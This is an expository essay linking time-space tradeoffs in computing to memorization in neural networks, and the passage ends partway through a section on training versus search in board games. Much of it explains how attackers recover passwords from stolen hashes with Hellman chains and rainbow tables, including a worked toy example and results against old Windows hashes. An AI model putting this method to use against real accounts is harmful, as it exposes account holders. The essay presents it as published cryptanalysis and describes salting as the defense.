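# Time-space tradeoffs, precomputation and memorization in neural networks

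## Computing an answer and looking it up

A time-space tradeoff is an exchange between the number of steps a computation takes and the amount of memory it uses. For example, someone who needs 7 × 8 can add up eight sevens or read 56 off a multiplication table. Both methods evaluate the same function, because a mathematical function only pairs each input with an output and doesn't specify how to find it.

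The chart on the wall is a lookup table, a stored list that gives the output for each input separately. Long multiplication is an algorithm, a finite list of instructions that yields the output for any input, including pairs of numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. The two methods use time and memory differently. Whoever made the table did the multiplication once, before any question came, which is called precomputation. The table then takes up stored space, which is memory filled before the question arrives. Online time, the number of steps between the question and the answer, is very short for someone reading the table.

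A table of single-digit products has 100 entries. A table for all pairs of numbers up to three digits has a million, and one for numbers up to ten digits has 10²⁰. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products and a comparable number of additions. Each further digit makes the table a hundred times larger but the procedure only a little longer. Long multiplication still uses the 100-entry table, since a schoolchild doing it recalls the single-digit products from memory. Many practical methods also combine computation with lookup.

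Computer scientists make the tradeoff precise by splitting a method into two algorithms, one that runs before the question arrives and one that runs after. *Improved Time-Space Tradeoffs for 3SUM-Indexing* (Dinur and Golovnev, 2025) studies a problem of this form. A preprocessing algorithm sees n whole numbers and writes a data structure of S bits. An online algorithm then receives a target number and uses the data structure to find two of the n numbers that add up to it, in time T. There are two trivial solutions. The first stores the n numbers in sorted order and, for each one, searches the list for the partner that would complete the sum, so S and T are both about n, up to logarithmic factors. The second stores all n² pairwise sums in sorted order and answers with a single quick search. For 1,000 numbers, the first solution searches a list of 1,000 entries a thousand times per question,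 while the second searches a list of a million entries once. Computing the million sums takes a lot of work, so the second solution saves work overall only if a thousand or more questions follow. Other methods fall between such extremes, including the rainbow tables that attackers use to recover passwords.

### Memoization

A program can also build its table as it runs. Memoization means saving each result a program computes, so that the program never computes it twice. Donald Michie proposed the idea in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (*Nature*, 1968). He wanted programs to improve their own efficiency while running, using a simple facility for rote learning.

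*'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning* (Popplestone, 1998) sets out Michie's argument with long quotations. Robin Popplestone wrote the routines that Michie used. Michie began from the truism that a function is neither the rule that evaluates it nor the table that represents it. He concluded that a programming language should give each function a "rule part" and a "rote part", and let the machine choose between them, or blend them, at each call. Every evaluation by rule adds an entry to the rote. He gave the example of a person who works out highest common factors on demand and keeps a card index of past answers. In the programming language POP-2, one line of code gave the factorial function a rote of at most 100 entries. Once such a program has worked out 5!, it needs only two multiplications to work out 7!.

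The standard example today is the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, in which each number from the third on is the sum of the two before it. If F(n) is the nth number, counting from F(0) = 0, a program that follows this definition literally finds F(40) by calling itself to find F(39) and F(38). Each of those calls makes two more, and so on down to F(1) and F(0). Most of this work is repetition. Stanford's *Memoization* (2019), a handout for a programming course, shows that the program computes F(38) twice, F(37) three times and F(33) 21 times, from scratch each time.

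The total number of calls, C(n), obeys a simple recurrence:

C(0) = C(1) = 1, and C(n) = C(n − 1) + C(n − 2) + 1,

where the final 1 counts the call itself. Thoma, in *Fibonacci, recursion and decorators*, tabulates 177 calls for n = 10 and 21,891 for n = 20. The same recurrence defines the Leonardo numbers, for which MathWorld's *Leonardo Number* gives the closed form 2F(n + 1) − 1. Since F(31) is 1,346,269, plain recursion makes 2,692,537 calls to find F(30). Ten more places along the sequence multiply the count by about 123.

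With memoization, the program checks its saved results before it calls itself, so it computes each of F(2) to F(30) only once. Each takes one addition, for a total of 29. The running time now grows in proportion to n instead of exponentially.

A faster program does not always use more memory. Programming Praxis' *Leonardo Numbers* (2015) compares two programs for the Leonardo sequence at n = 30. The recursive one took 193 milliseconds and allocated about 21.5 million bytes over the run. The other works up from the start of the sequence, keeping only the last two numbers. It allocated 3,376 bytes and finished too quickly for the timer to register. The exponential running time came from a wasteful procedure, and a better procedure removed it without keeping a table. Memoization also does little where calls do not repeat. The Stanford handout gives the examples of listing every ordering or every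 subset of n items, where nearly every call is new and a saved result has no second use.

Memoization is easily confused with memorization. A memoizing program uses a rule to compute results and stores them in a table. If someone deletes the table, the program becomes slower but its answers stay correct, because it can compute them again. In the study of neural networks, memorization means that a trained network stores particular training examples rather than a rule that covers them. The network may have no rule for computing the answer to a memorized example, in which case removing what it stored removes the answer.

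### Stored space and working space

The Stanford version of the Fibonacci program creates an empty table when a question arrives, fills it, and discards it after answering. Memory used only while answering a question is called working space. Michie's rote keeps its entries from one question to the next, so they count as stored space by the time the second question comes. Dinur and Golovnev's S measures only stored space. Their model ignores the online algorithm's working space, although they note as a drawback of one earlier method that its online algorithm can need far more memory than the stored data takes up.

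The best-known recent theorem about space in computing concerns working space alone. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proved that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine can run in space of order √(t log t). A multitape Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on several long tapes, moving one cell at a time. It can touch at most about t cells in t steps, so t is the obvious bound on space. For 50 years, the best general improvement was the t/log t bound of John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is about 25 billion cells and the new one is about 6 million.

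Williams's method divides the computation into blocks of b steps. The contents of a tape after each block depend on a few stretches of tape as earlier blocks left them, and those depend on still earlier blocks. These dependencies form a tree about t/b levels high, with about b bits at each node. Evaluating the tree in the obvious way requires storing b bits for every level, or about t bits in total, which saves no space. An algorithm by James Cook and Ian Mertz reduces this by using the same memory at every level, adding new values to whatever a register already contains instead of storing them in fresh space. The total falls to about b + (t/b) log b, and setting b to √(t log t) balances the two terms.

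The simulation takes much longer than the original computation because it computes the same blocks repeatedly. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) puts its running time at 2 to the power of O(√(t log t)), which is exponentially worse than the original t. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) judged practical uses unlikely for that reason. In CACM's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained that the result is possible because a program can reuse memory but not time. Williams left open whether a comparable memory saving holds for general random-access machines, which, like ordinary computers, can jump to any memory cell in one step. Henzinger and colleagues report that a manuscript from OpenAI now gives a working-space bound of about t to the power 4/5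 for those machines.

Williams's theorem does not bear on the size of a lookup table. In its setting, the memory holds only the input when the computation begins, and everything else is written there afterward. The machine's program may contain a small table, but that table stays the same size however long the inputs become. So the theorem does not imply that a table of a million answers could shrink to a thousand. The simulation also makes the opposite trade from a table, since it uses enormously more time to save working memory, whereas a table uses memory to save time. Headlines about the power of memory over time are therefore poor evidence for the power of large stored tables, and equally poor evidence about the number of parameters in a neural network.

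### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them using its parameters as the weights, and applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The resulting list goes to the next layer. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

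In a neural network, the parameters are stored space, the lists of numbers passed between layers are working space, and the online time is the time the forward pass takes. Depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, which is the number of layers. Width is the amount of computation done in parallel within a layer. More hardware can speed up the work within a layer, because the sums there don't depend on one another, but the layers must still run in order.

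Networks with the same number of stored weights can have very different shapes. A simple layer with w inputs and w outputs needs w² weights, so a million weights are enough for 100 layers of width 100 or a single layer of width 1,000. The first network can carry out 100 steps in succession, while the second can carry out only one.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each. In every layer, an operation called attention carries information between tokens, and a second operation then transforms each token's list separately. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, predicts the next token. The number of layers is fixed in advance and is the same for hard and easy questions, which limits what a single pass can compute. A model can partly overcome this limit by writing out intermediate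 steps, because it runs another forward pass for each token it writes. Transformers tend to have few layers relative to their number of parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, or nearly two billion per layer.

Training sets a network's parameters. A training program runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many times. Because this happens before any user asks a question, it is precomputation on a very large scale. Michie's proposal allowed for something similar. Besides letting the rule add entries to the rote, he let the rule modify itself to agree better with a rote that might have come from elsewhere. Popplestone observed that on this reading some data mining also counts as memoization. In a network's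 training, the examples correspond to the rote, and the parameters change to fit them.

Generalization is a network's success on inputs that were absent from its training. Suppose a network trains on 80 of the 100 single-digit products. If it answers those 80 correctly, it could have learned a rule for multiplying or just stored a list of the examples. We can distinguish the two only by testing the network on the other 20, which a list of the first 80 would not contain. Even this test is indirect. Michie's memo functions keep the rule and the stored answers in separate parts, so an engineer could inspect one to see which part had supplied an answer. A network has no such separation, and the same parameters may take part in both.

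Transformers have few layers and very many parameters, but this shape alone does not show whether they tend to look answers up or compute them. A network with little time and a lot of storage might fit its training examples most easily by storing them. It could also use its width to compute in parallel. For example, the 100 digit products needed to multiply two ten-digit numbers do not depend on one another, so a wide layer could compute them all at once without storing a list of finished answers. Determining how a wide network uses its parameters therefore requires evidence about its circuits and training.

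If storage can be traded for computation, a more philosophical question is whether this removes the distinction between a general algorithm and a lookup table or makes it more exact. Michie's truism can seem to remove it, since rule and rote evaluate the same function and a machine can switch between them from one call to the next. The multiplication example suggests that the distinction remains, because a full table for ten-digit numbers needs 10²⁰ entries, while the instructions for long multiplication are no longer than they were for two-digit numbers. How much this difference in size matters depends on how much storage it takes to save a given amount of online time.

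## Rainbow tables and the range between search and lookup

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Login systems use such functions to avoid storing passwords. When a user picks a password, the system stores only the function's output, called the hash. At the next login, it hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. To recover a password from a stolen hash y, an attacker must find which of the N possible passwords hashes to y.

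Exhaustive search hashes the N possible passwords one at a time until a hash matches. It stores almost nothing and takes N/2 steps on average. At the other extreme, an attacker hashes all N passwords in advance and stores every hash, in sorted order, next to its password. The attacker can then look up the password for any hash at once, but the lookup table has N entries.

*A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) introduced the first general method between search and lookup. Hellman targeted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with about 7 × 10¹⁶ keys, but the method works on any one-way function that behaves like a random one. For a function with N possible inputs, it takes about N steps of precomputation, then finds an input in about N^(2/3) steps using about N^(2/3) words of memory.

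### Hellman's chains

The method needs a reduction function, a rule that turns any hash into some password. The function only has to be quick and always give the same password for the same hash, which need not be the password that produced the hash. For DES, Hellman suggested dropping the last 8 bits of the 64-bit output, which leaves 56 bits, the length of a key.

With such a rule, an attacker can build chains. She picks a starting password, hashes it, reduces the hash to a second password, hashes that, and so on for t steps. She does this from m starting points and keeps only the first and last password of each chain. She discards everything in between because she can recompute it.

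A small example shows how she gets it back. Let the passwords be the whole numbers from 0 to 19, and let the hash of x be the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 101. Doubling repeatedly, and subtracting 101 whenever the result exceeds 100, gives the hashes of 0 to 19 in order:

1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 27, 54, 7, 14, 28, 56, 11, 22, 44, 88, 75, 49, 98.

The reduction function takes the remainder after division by 20. So password 5 has hash 32, which reduces to 12. Five chains of three steps look like this:

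| Stored start | Chain | Stored end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 1 → 2 → 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 → 12 → 16 → 8 | 8 |
| 13 | 13 → 11 → 8 → 14 | 14 |
| 17 | 17 → 15 → 4 → 16 | 16 |
| 19 | 19 → 18 → 9 → 7 | 7 |

The attacker stores five pairs. The first three passwords in each chain are the ones she can recover, and here all 15 are different.

Now suppose she has the hash 28. She reduces it to 8, which is the stored end of the chain that starts at 5. If the password is in that chain, it comes just before the end. She recomputes 5 → 12 → 16 and hashes 16, but gets 88. The match was a false alarm because 28 and 88 both reduce to 8. She then hashes 8 and gets 54, which reduces to 14, the end of the chain that starts at 13. The password should therefore be two places before the end of that chain. She recomputes 13 → 11, hashes 11, and gets 28. The search took six hashes, while trying the passwords in order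 from 0 would have taken twelve.

The five chains miss 3, 6, 7, 10 and 14. Adding a chain that starts at 3 would help only a little, because its next password is 8, which is already in the chain from 13, and the two chains are identical from there. Chains that merge like this waste storage, and the waste grows with the table. A second table with a different reduction function avoids the problem. If the attacker adds 6 to each hash before dividing by 20, the chains 3 → 14 → 8 → 0, 6 → 10 → 0 → 7 and 7 → 13 → 17 → 1 cover the five missing passwords, so eight stored pairs now cover all 20.

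### The tradeoff formula

Merging limits the useful size of a table. A table of m chains with t steps each contains about mt passwords, so each step of a new chain has about an mt/N chance of landing on one of them. Over t steps, the expected number of hits is mt²/N. Once mt² reaches N, a typical new chain runs into an old one, and Hellman showed that enlarging the table further gains little. He calculated that about 80% of the entries are distinct at that size. He checked the estimate on a version of DES cut down to 1,024 keys, using tables of ten chains with ten steps each. His formula predicted that a table would cover at least 7.7% of the keys. Twenty tables with different reduction functions each covered between 6.8% and 9.1%, and together they covered 81.3%.

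A table at the limit mt² = N covers about N/t passwords, or one in t. The attacker therefore needs about t tables, each with its own reduction function. Chains in different tables can pass through the same password without merging, since they reduce its hash differently. The totals, as Novotný and Rupp, in *Realtime A5/1 Attacks with Precomputation Tables*, set them out, are:

M = m × t, because there are t tables with m stored pairs each,

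T = t × t, because the attacker takes up to t steps in each of t tables,

T × M² = t² × m²t² = (mt²)² = N².

Here M is the storage space and T is the online time. Ignoring constant factors, logarithms and false alarms, doubling M cuts T to a quarter.

For N = 10¹², setting m and t to 10,000 gives M = 10⁸ and T = 10⁸. The attacker stores 100 million pairs instead of a table of a trillion entries, and takes 100 million steps instead of up to a trillion. Shorter chains use more storage and less time. With t = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000, the attacker stores a billion pairs and needs only a million steps. At M = 10⁶, the formula gives T = 10¹², so the attacker stores a million pairs and does no better than exhaustive search, which requires no storage.

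### Rainbow tables

In 2003, Philippe Oechslin's *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* replaced Hellman's single reduction function per table with a different one for each step along the chain. Oechslin named the result a rainbow table. Two rainbow chains that reach the same password merge only if they reach it at the same step, since otherwise they reduce its hash differently and separate again. In the toy example, a chain from 3 would reach 8 after one step and the chain from 13 would reach it after two, so they would separate.

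A single rainbow table can therefore replace t of Hellman's tables. It has mt chains of t steps, the same number of stored pairs, and about the same coverage. To test whether the password is in the last column, the attacker applies that column's reduction function to the hash and looks up the result. Testing the second-to-last column takes one additional hash computation, the third-to-last takes two, and so on, for a total of t(t − 1)/2, compared with t² for t of Hellman's tables. This halves the constant in the tradeoff formula but leaves the exponents unchanged.

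In practice Oechslin gained more than that. He attacked the LanManager hash, an old Windows format that converts letters to capitals and splits a password into two halves of at most seven characters, leaving about 2³⁷ alphanumeric possibilities for each half. Five rainbow tables totalling 1.4 GB recovered all 500 of his test passwords in an average of 13.6 seconds each, with a predicted success rate of 99.9%. Ronald Rivest's earlier refinement of Hellman's method took 101 seconds with the same amount of data. In Rivest's version, a chain stops when it reaches a password with an easily recognized pattern, such as ten leading zero bits. This rule saves memory lookups but makes the chains vary in length, which produces extra false alarms. Oechslin attributed most of the difference in speed to those false alarms.

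His workstation computed 700,000 hashes per second, so exhaustive search would have taken about 27 hours on average. A complete table with the same eight bytes per entry would have filled about 1.1 terabytes, nearly 800 times the space he used.

False alarms still accounted for most of the work. Hellman had estimated that they would add at most 50% to the computation. Avoine, Junod and Oechslin (2005), in *Time-Memory Trade-Offs*, put the figure at 125% for the Windows tables. They reduced it by also storing, for each chain, whether the value at one chosen position is odd or even. If the value at that position in the attacker's own chain doesn't match, she can reject the false alarm without rebuilding the stored chain. One bit per chain increased storage by 0.89% and cut the time by about 11%. Using the same memory for additional chains would have cut it by less than 2%. They also showed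 that a single rainbow table free of merges can cover at most about 86% of the passwords, however large the attacker makes it, so near-certain success requires several tables.

### When precomputation pays

Covering N passwords takes at least N hash computations in advance, so an attacker with only one hash to invert does better to search, which takes N/2 steps on average. If precomputation takes P steps and each lookup takes T, precomputing saves work over k hashes when P + kT is less than kN/2. In the ideal case, where P equals N and T is small, that happens at the third hash.

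Real tables take more work to build, because chains overlap and the last few passwords are hard to reach. Oechslin's took about ten times the work of hashing every password once, so their total work matched that of exhaustive search at around 20 passwords. Avoine, in *Cracking Passwords with Time-memory Trade-offs*, gives a more extreme case for the same Windows format. Precomputation took 33 days, and each password then took 0.226 seconds, compared with an average of 2 hours 15 minutes for exhaustive search. Those tables save total work only after about 350 passwords. Avoine also lists reasons to build or use tables other than saving total work. An attacker may have only a short time to act, or may have a weak computer but be able to download tables someone else computed. Defenders use them too. Losby (2026), in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, announced that the security company Mandiant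 was releasing rainbow tables for an outdated Windows login protocol to persuade organizations to stop using it.

Memory also costs money. Hellman's design for a DES machine used about $4 million of hardware and a year of precomputation to recover 100 keys a day, at roughly $10 per key, compared with an estimated $5,000 by exhaustive search. It kept costs down by working on 100 keys at once. *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs* (Amirazizi and Hellman, 1988) later showed that the usual tradeoffs have no asymptotic advantage over exhaustive search. This is plausible because a single search of 10⁸ steps that ties up 10⁸ words of memory uses 10¹⁶ word-steps, while exhaustive search over 10¹² passwords needs 10¹² steps and hardly any memory. The paper proposed having many processors share one large memory, so that doubling the cost of the machine quadruples the rate of solutions.

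All of these calculations assume that the questions concern the same function, which system designers can prevent. In *Password Security*, Morris and Thompson (1979) described the defense now called salting, which they had added to Unix. When a user sets a password, the system picks a random 12-bit number, the salt, appends it to the password before hashing, and stores it openly beside the hash. Each password then has 4,096 possible hashes. Guessing one user's password from scratch is no harder than before, because the attacker can read the salt, but a table computed for one salt is useless for the others.

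By the tradeoff formula, an attacker with room for 10⁸ pairs needs about 10⁸ steps to search 10¹² possible passwords without salt. With 4,096 salts, she can store only about 24,000 pairs for each, and Hellman's method beats exhaustive search here only with more than a million. The precomputation also grows by a factor of 4,096, and each further bit of salt doubles it. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul (2026), in *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime*, count rainbow tables among the reasons salting became standard practice. The Windows formats that Oechslin and Avoine attacked had no salt.

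### How good the curve can be

Hellman suspected that his method could be improved, and nobody yet knows by how much. Andrew Yao proved the best general limit in 1990, showing that S × T must be at least about N, where S is the stored space in bits. For N = 10¹², this does not rule out a method that uses a million bits and a million steps. *The Function-Inversion Problem* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2019) points out that Hellman's method applied to AES-128, a cipher in everyday use, needs about 2⁸⁶ of both time and space, which is likely far beyond any realistic attacker. A method that reached Yao's limit would need 2⁶⁴ of each.

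Proofs of such limits often use compression. A random function cannot be described in fewer bits than it contains. If a stored string made it possible to invert the function in T steps, a description could include that string and leave out about N/T of the function's values, which the inversion method would recover. The string must therefore contain at least about N/T bits, or the description would be too short.

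Yao's limit is exactly right for permutations. Each output of a permutation comes from exactly one input, so chains never merge, and applying the function repeatedly leads around closed loops. An attacker can place a marker every t steps around the loops and store each marker with the one before it. To reverse y, she walks forward from y to the next marker, jumps back to the previous one, and walks forward again until she reaches the input that produces y. This takes about t steps and N/t markers, so T × M = N. Hellman's formula has a square because chains can merge in other functions, which forces the attacker to keep many tables and search them all.

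Functions that map many inputs to the same output are harder to invert than random ones, because their chains quickly merge into a few paths. In 1991, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor addressed this by storing a list of sampled inputs and outputs, which catches the most common outputs, and running a version of Hellman's method on the rest. Their method works for every function, but it needs more time for the same amount of storage, with T × S³ = N³.

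That bound stood for about thirty years. Golovnev, Guo and colleagues, in *Revisiting Time-Space Tradeoffs for Function Inversion*, improved it for cases where T is larger than S, to T² × S² = N³. Their main change was to stop storing the list. Both algorithms, the one that runs in advance and the one that answers questions, use the same random numbers to choose the sampled inputs, so the second can recompute the list when it needs it. The list can then be as long as the online time allows instead of having to fit in storage. With N = 10¹² and constant and logarithmic factors left out, the known results compare as follows:

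| Stored entries | Yao's lower limit on steps | Hellman's method, random function | Best general method, any function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 10⁷ | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 10¹⁰ | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| 10¹² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two papers from 2026 improve on earlier methods in particular cases. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul matched Yao's limit for arbitrary functions, but only when the online time is very short. They store a few extra bits for each output to select among many reduction functions, so that the chains never overlap. With t steps of online time, the method reduces storage by a factor of t, where t is at most about log N/log log N. For a trillion inputs, that limit is about seven, ignoring constants. *Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) addresses the task of finding every input that gives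 a certain output. With 10¹⁰ of storage and an output shared by 1,000 of a trillion inputs, its method takes about 10⁷ steps, compared with about 10⁹ for the previous general method. The data structure resembles a set of rainbow tables and is proven to work for arbitrary functions.

The same methods apply outside cryptography. Finding two of n numbers with a given sum means inverting a function whose inputs are the n² pairs and whose output is a pair's sum. For 1,000 numbers, Fiat and Naor's formula gives a search of about 64 steps using about 250,000 stored entries, which is more than the 1,000 in a sorted list of the numbers and less than the million in a full table of sums. Dinur and Golovnev find it surprising that a tool designed for functions with no structure remains the best known for so many structured problems. They suggest that applying a function repeatedly destroys most of the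 structure an algorithm could exploit.

Raising the lower limit looks difficult for a different reason. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan proved that any improvement on Yao's bound would also yield new limits on circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple gates that compute a function on inputs of one length. Complexity theorists have been trying to prove such limits since the 1970s. The result leaves open whether Yao's bound is the best possible. For a restricted class of methods that includes Hellman's and rainbow tables, Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had already shown that the T × S² = N² curve is the best possible, so beating it would take a new kind of algorithm. *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025) still describes the gap between Yao's bound and Hellman's curve as wide.

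Hellman's method and its successors also need many sequential steps, because each link in a chain depends on the one before. Extra processors can search different tables but cannot speed up a single chain. Golovnev and colleagues studied algorithms that must choose all their evaluations of the function at once. The best one they found beats the trivial methods only by logarithmic factors, and they proved that no algorithm that just guesses a list of candidates and checks each can do much better. It is not known whether a cleverer parallel method exists. All known methods that reach the favorable part of the curve take many steps one after another, which a network with few layers cannot do in a single pass.

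Rainbow tables are hard to classify as either tables or procedures. Oechslin's 1.4 GB contained 175 million pairs of passwords, and no pair matched a hash with its password. Each pair represented a chain of 4,666 steps that the attacker could rebuild because she also had the hash function, a short program. The method therefore doesn't help with a list of answers that no short program can produce. Where such a program exists, the chain length t determines how much is stored and how much is computed. At t = 1, Hellman's construction is a complete lookup table. As t grows, the attacker stores less and computes more, until at t = √N she does as much work as if she had stored nothing. Between these extremes, time T and memory M satisfy T × M² = N².

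## Precomputed results and recorded facts

A table of five-figure logarithms for the numbers from 1.0000 to 9.9999 has 90,000 entries of five digits each, or about 1.5 million bits. In a town with 90,000 telephone subscribers and five-digit numbers, the column of numbers in the directory is the same size. A short program can rebuild a lost logarithm table because a formula gives every entry, but replacing a lost directory requires the telephone company's records.

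If a telephone company assigned its numbers at random, a careful encoding of the directory could save about 6% of the space, because no two subscribers share a number. The remaining 1.4 million bits would have to be stored somewhere, however much computation the reader did. Rainbow tables, like logarithm tables, hold precomputed results, since an attacker can recompute their chains.

A stored answer is a recomputable result if a short program could also produce it, given time, as with an entry in a logarithm table. The numbers in a telephone directory are recorded facts, meaning stored answers that no program shorter than the record itself could produce.

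### Description length

The description length of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. It is usually called Kolmogorov complexity, after Andrei Kolmogorov, who founded the theory along with Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin. Li and Vitanyi explain in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* that a string of n ones has a description of about log n bits, since the program only has to state n. The digits of π pass statistical tests for randomness, but a short program can print any number of them.

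The length of the shortest program that prints a string depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed number of bits. A program in one language can run in another if an interpreter comes first, and the interpreter is the same length for every string. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Charles Bennett records a listener's question about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses "H". Bennett replied that such a computer would not be simple, and that its description lengths could differ from a plain machine's by as much as the information content of the genome. Building recorded facts into the machine shortens the program, but the facts still take up space in the machine.

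A function has a description length too, because its lookup table is a string of bits. Consider functions that take n bits and return one bit. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so each table has 2ⁿ bits, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) different tables. The number of programs shorter than L bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L − 1) = 2^L − 1,

and each program prints at most one table. Setting L to 2ⁿ − c shows that fewer than one function in 2^c has a description more than c bits shorter than its table. For n = 10, the table has 1,024 bits. Fewer than one function in a thousand can save more than 10 of them, and fewer than one in a million can save more than 20.

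The argument holds for any running time, so for almost every function, no amount of online computation can replace the table. The rare exceptions are functions that someone can define in a few lines, such as multiplication and logarithms.

Hellman's method is consistent with this, even though it works on random functions, which have no short description, because the attacker can run the function forward whenever she likes. Conditional description length accounts for this access by measuring the shortest program that prints a string when given some other string as input. Given the function, a short program can print the entire inverse table by trying every input, so the inverse is a recomputable result for anyone who has the function.

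### Adding a time limit

A short program is of little use if it takes too long to run. Time-bounded description length, written Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes it as the best compression achievable when decompression has a time limit. For the logarithm table, Kᵗ is likely to be large when t allows little more than copying, and it falls to perhaps a few thousand bits once t is long enough to apply the formula 90,000 times. For the directory, Kᵗ never falls below about 1.4 million bits. Plotting Kᵗ against t shows the tradeoff for a single object, and the curve for recorded facts is nearly flat.

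Leonid Levin combined program length and time into one number, Kt. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it as

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log t,

where p is a program of |p| bits that prints x in at most t steps, and the logarithm is to base 2, rounded up. Doubling the running time costs as much as one more bit of program. If a 5,000-bit program prints the logarithm table in 100 million steps, the sum is 5,027, compared with about 1.5 million for a program that contains the table. A program of the same length that needed a trillion steps would score only 13 more.

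The formula gives time so little weight because it matches the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find a program by trial and error. There are 2^|p| strings of length |p|, so running each for t steps takes 2^|p| × t steps, and the logarithm of that is |p| + log t. Someone waiting for an answer would give time much more weight, so Kᵗ with a fixed time limit is the more useful measure for practical tradeoffs.

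### Logical depth

Two strings can have equally short descriptions but take very different amounts of work to produce from them. Bennett's logical depth measures this work. He imagines a monkey typing random bits into a computer, and considers all the runs that happen to print x. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x at all, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

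Pₜ(x)/P(x) < 2^(−b).

Short programs contribute most to these probabilities because the monkey is far more likely to type them. Roughly, a string is deep if all its short programs are slow.

The directory is shallow, because its shortest programs do little more than copy it, which is fast. A million zeros are also shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. The second million digits of π might be deep. Bennett knew of no program for them that was both short and fast, but nobody had proved that none exists. He did construct provably deep strings, using a short program that simulates every computation of up to 2^N steps and then prints the first N-bit string that those computations are very unlikely to produce. Running the program would take time double-exponential in N, which is impractical.

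Depth measures the work needed to produce an object, which may be less than the work someone did to make it. Plain recursion can make millions of calls to find one Fibonacci number, but a list of Fibonacci numbers is not deep, because repeated addition produces it quickly. Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one, a result he called the "slow-growth law". A deep table therefore requires either a long precomputation or a copy of something that is already deep.

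### The halting probability

Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, packs very long computations into very few bits. It is the probability that the monkey's program ever stops.

Suppose, for example, that a computer accepts only the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, which the monkey types with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. If 0 and 110 eventually stop and the others run forever, Ω is 0.625, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows the digits 101 can run all four programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that have stopped. Program 0 stops at once, for a total of 0.5. Program 110 might run for a trillion years, but when it stops, the total reaches 0.625, and she knows that the other two will never stop. Without the three digits, she could never be sure of that.

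An ordinary programming language has infinitely many programs. The same procedure uses the first n bits of its Ω to determine which programs of up to n bits stop. A list of the answers for every program of up to 50 bits could have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, and 50 bits of Ω can replace it. The online time needed to recover the answers grows faster than any computable function of n. No program much shorter than n bits can print the first n bits of Ω, and Bennett describes these digits as a maximally compressed form of the information needed to solve the halting problem. The size of a store therefore does not limit how much computation its contents can replace.

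### Two meanings of memorization

| Stored object | Shortest description | Work needed to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Very short | Little |
| Table of logarithms | Short | One short calculation per entry |
| Second million digits of π | Short | A long calculation, as far as anyone knows |
| Randomly assigned telephone numbers | Nearly as long as the list | Little more than copying |
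| First n bits of Ω | About n bits | Little more than copying |
| Halting answers for all programs up to n bits | About n bits | More than any computable function of n |

"Memorization" can refer to storing a result that could be recomputed, such as 7 × 8 = 56, or a recorded fact, such as a telephone number. The time-space tradeoff applies only to results that can be recomputed. A network may have memorized the product without having any rule for multiplication, but such a rule exists, and a network with more time to compute could use it instead. No rule produces the telephone number, so storing it takes up some of the network's capacity, and extra layers cannot recover a number that was missing from the training data.

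We can't always tell whether a stored item is a precomputed result or a recorded fact. Bennett points out that a short program that outputs a string proves that the string has a short description, but in general there is no way to prove that no such program exists. Data that looks like a list of recorded facts may be the output of a short program that nobody has found.

### Exchanging training for search

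Training is precomputation, so it should be able to replace work at inference time when the answers can be computed from scratch. Board games are a good test because their rules fit in a short program, and the best move can be computed from those rules given enough time.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method in which a network learns by playing against itself. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a tree search improves on its choices by examining possible continuations. Jones trained about 200 models, from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and saved each model at several stages of training. On a 9 × 9 board, he varied the size of the search from 1 node to 512.

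For the same playing strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much compute at play. Since 15 is about 10^1.18, this gives a curve of

(compute at play) × (training compute)^1.18 = constant.

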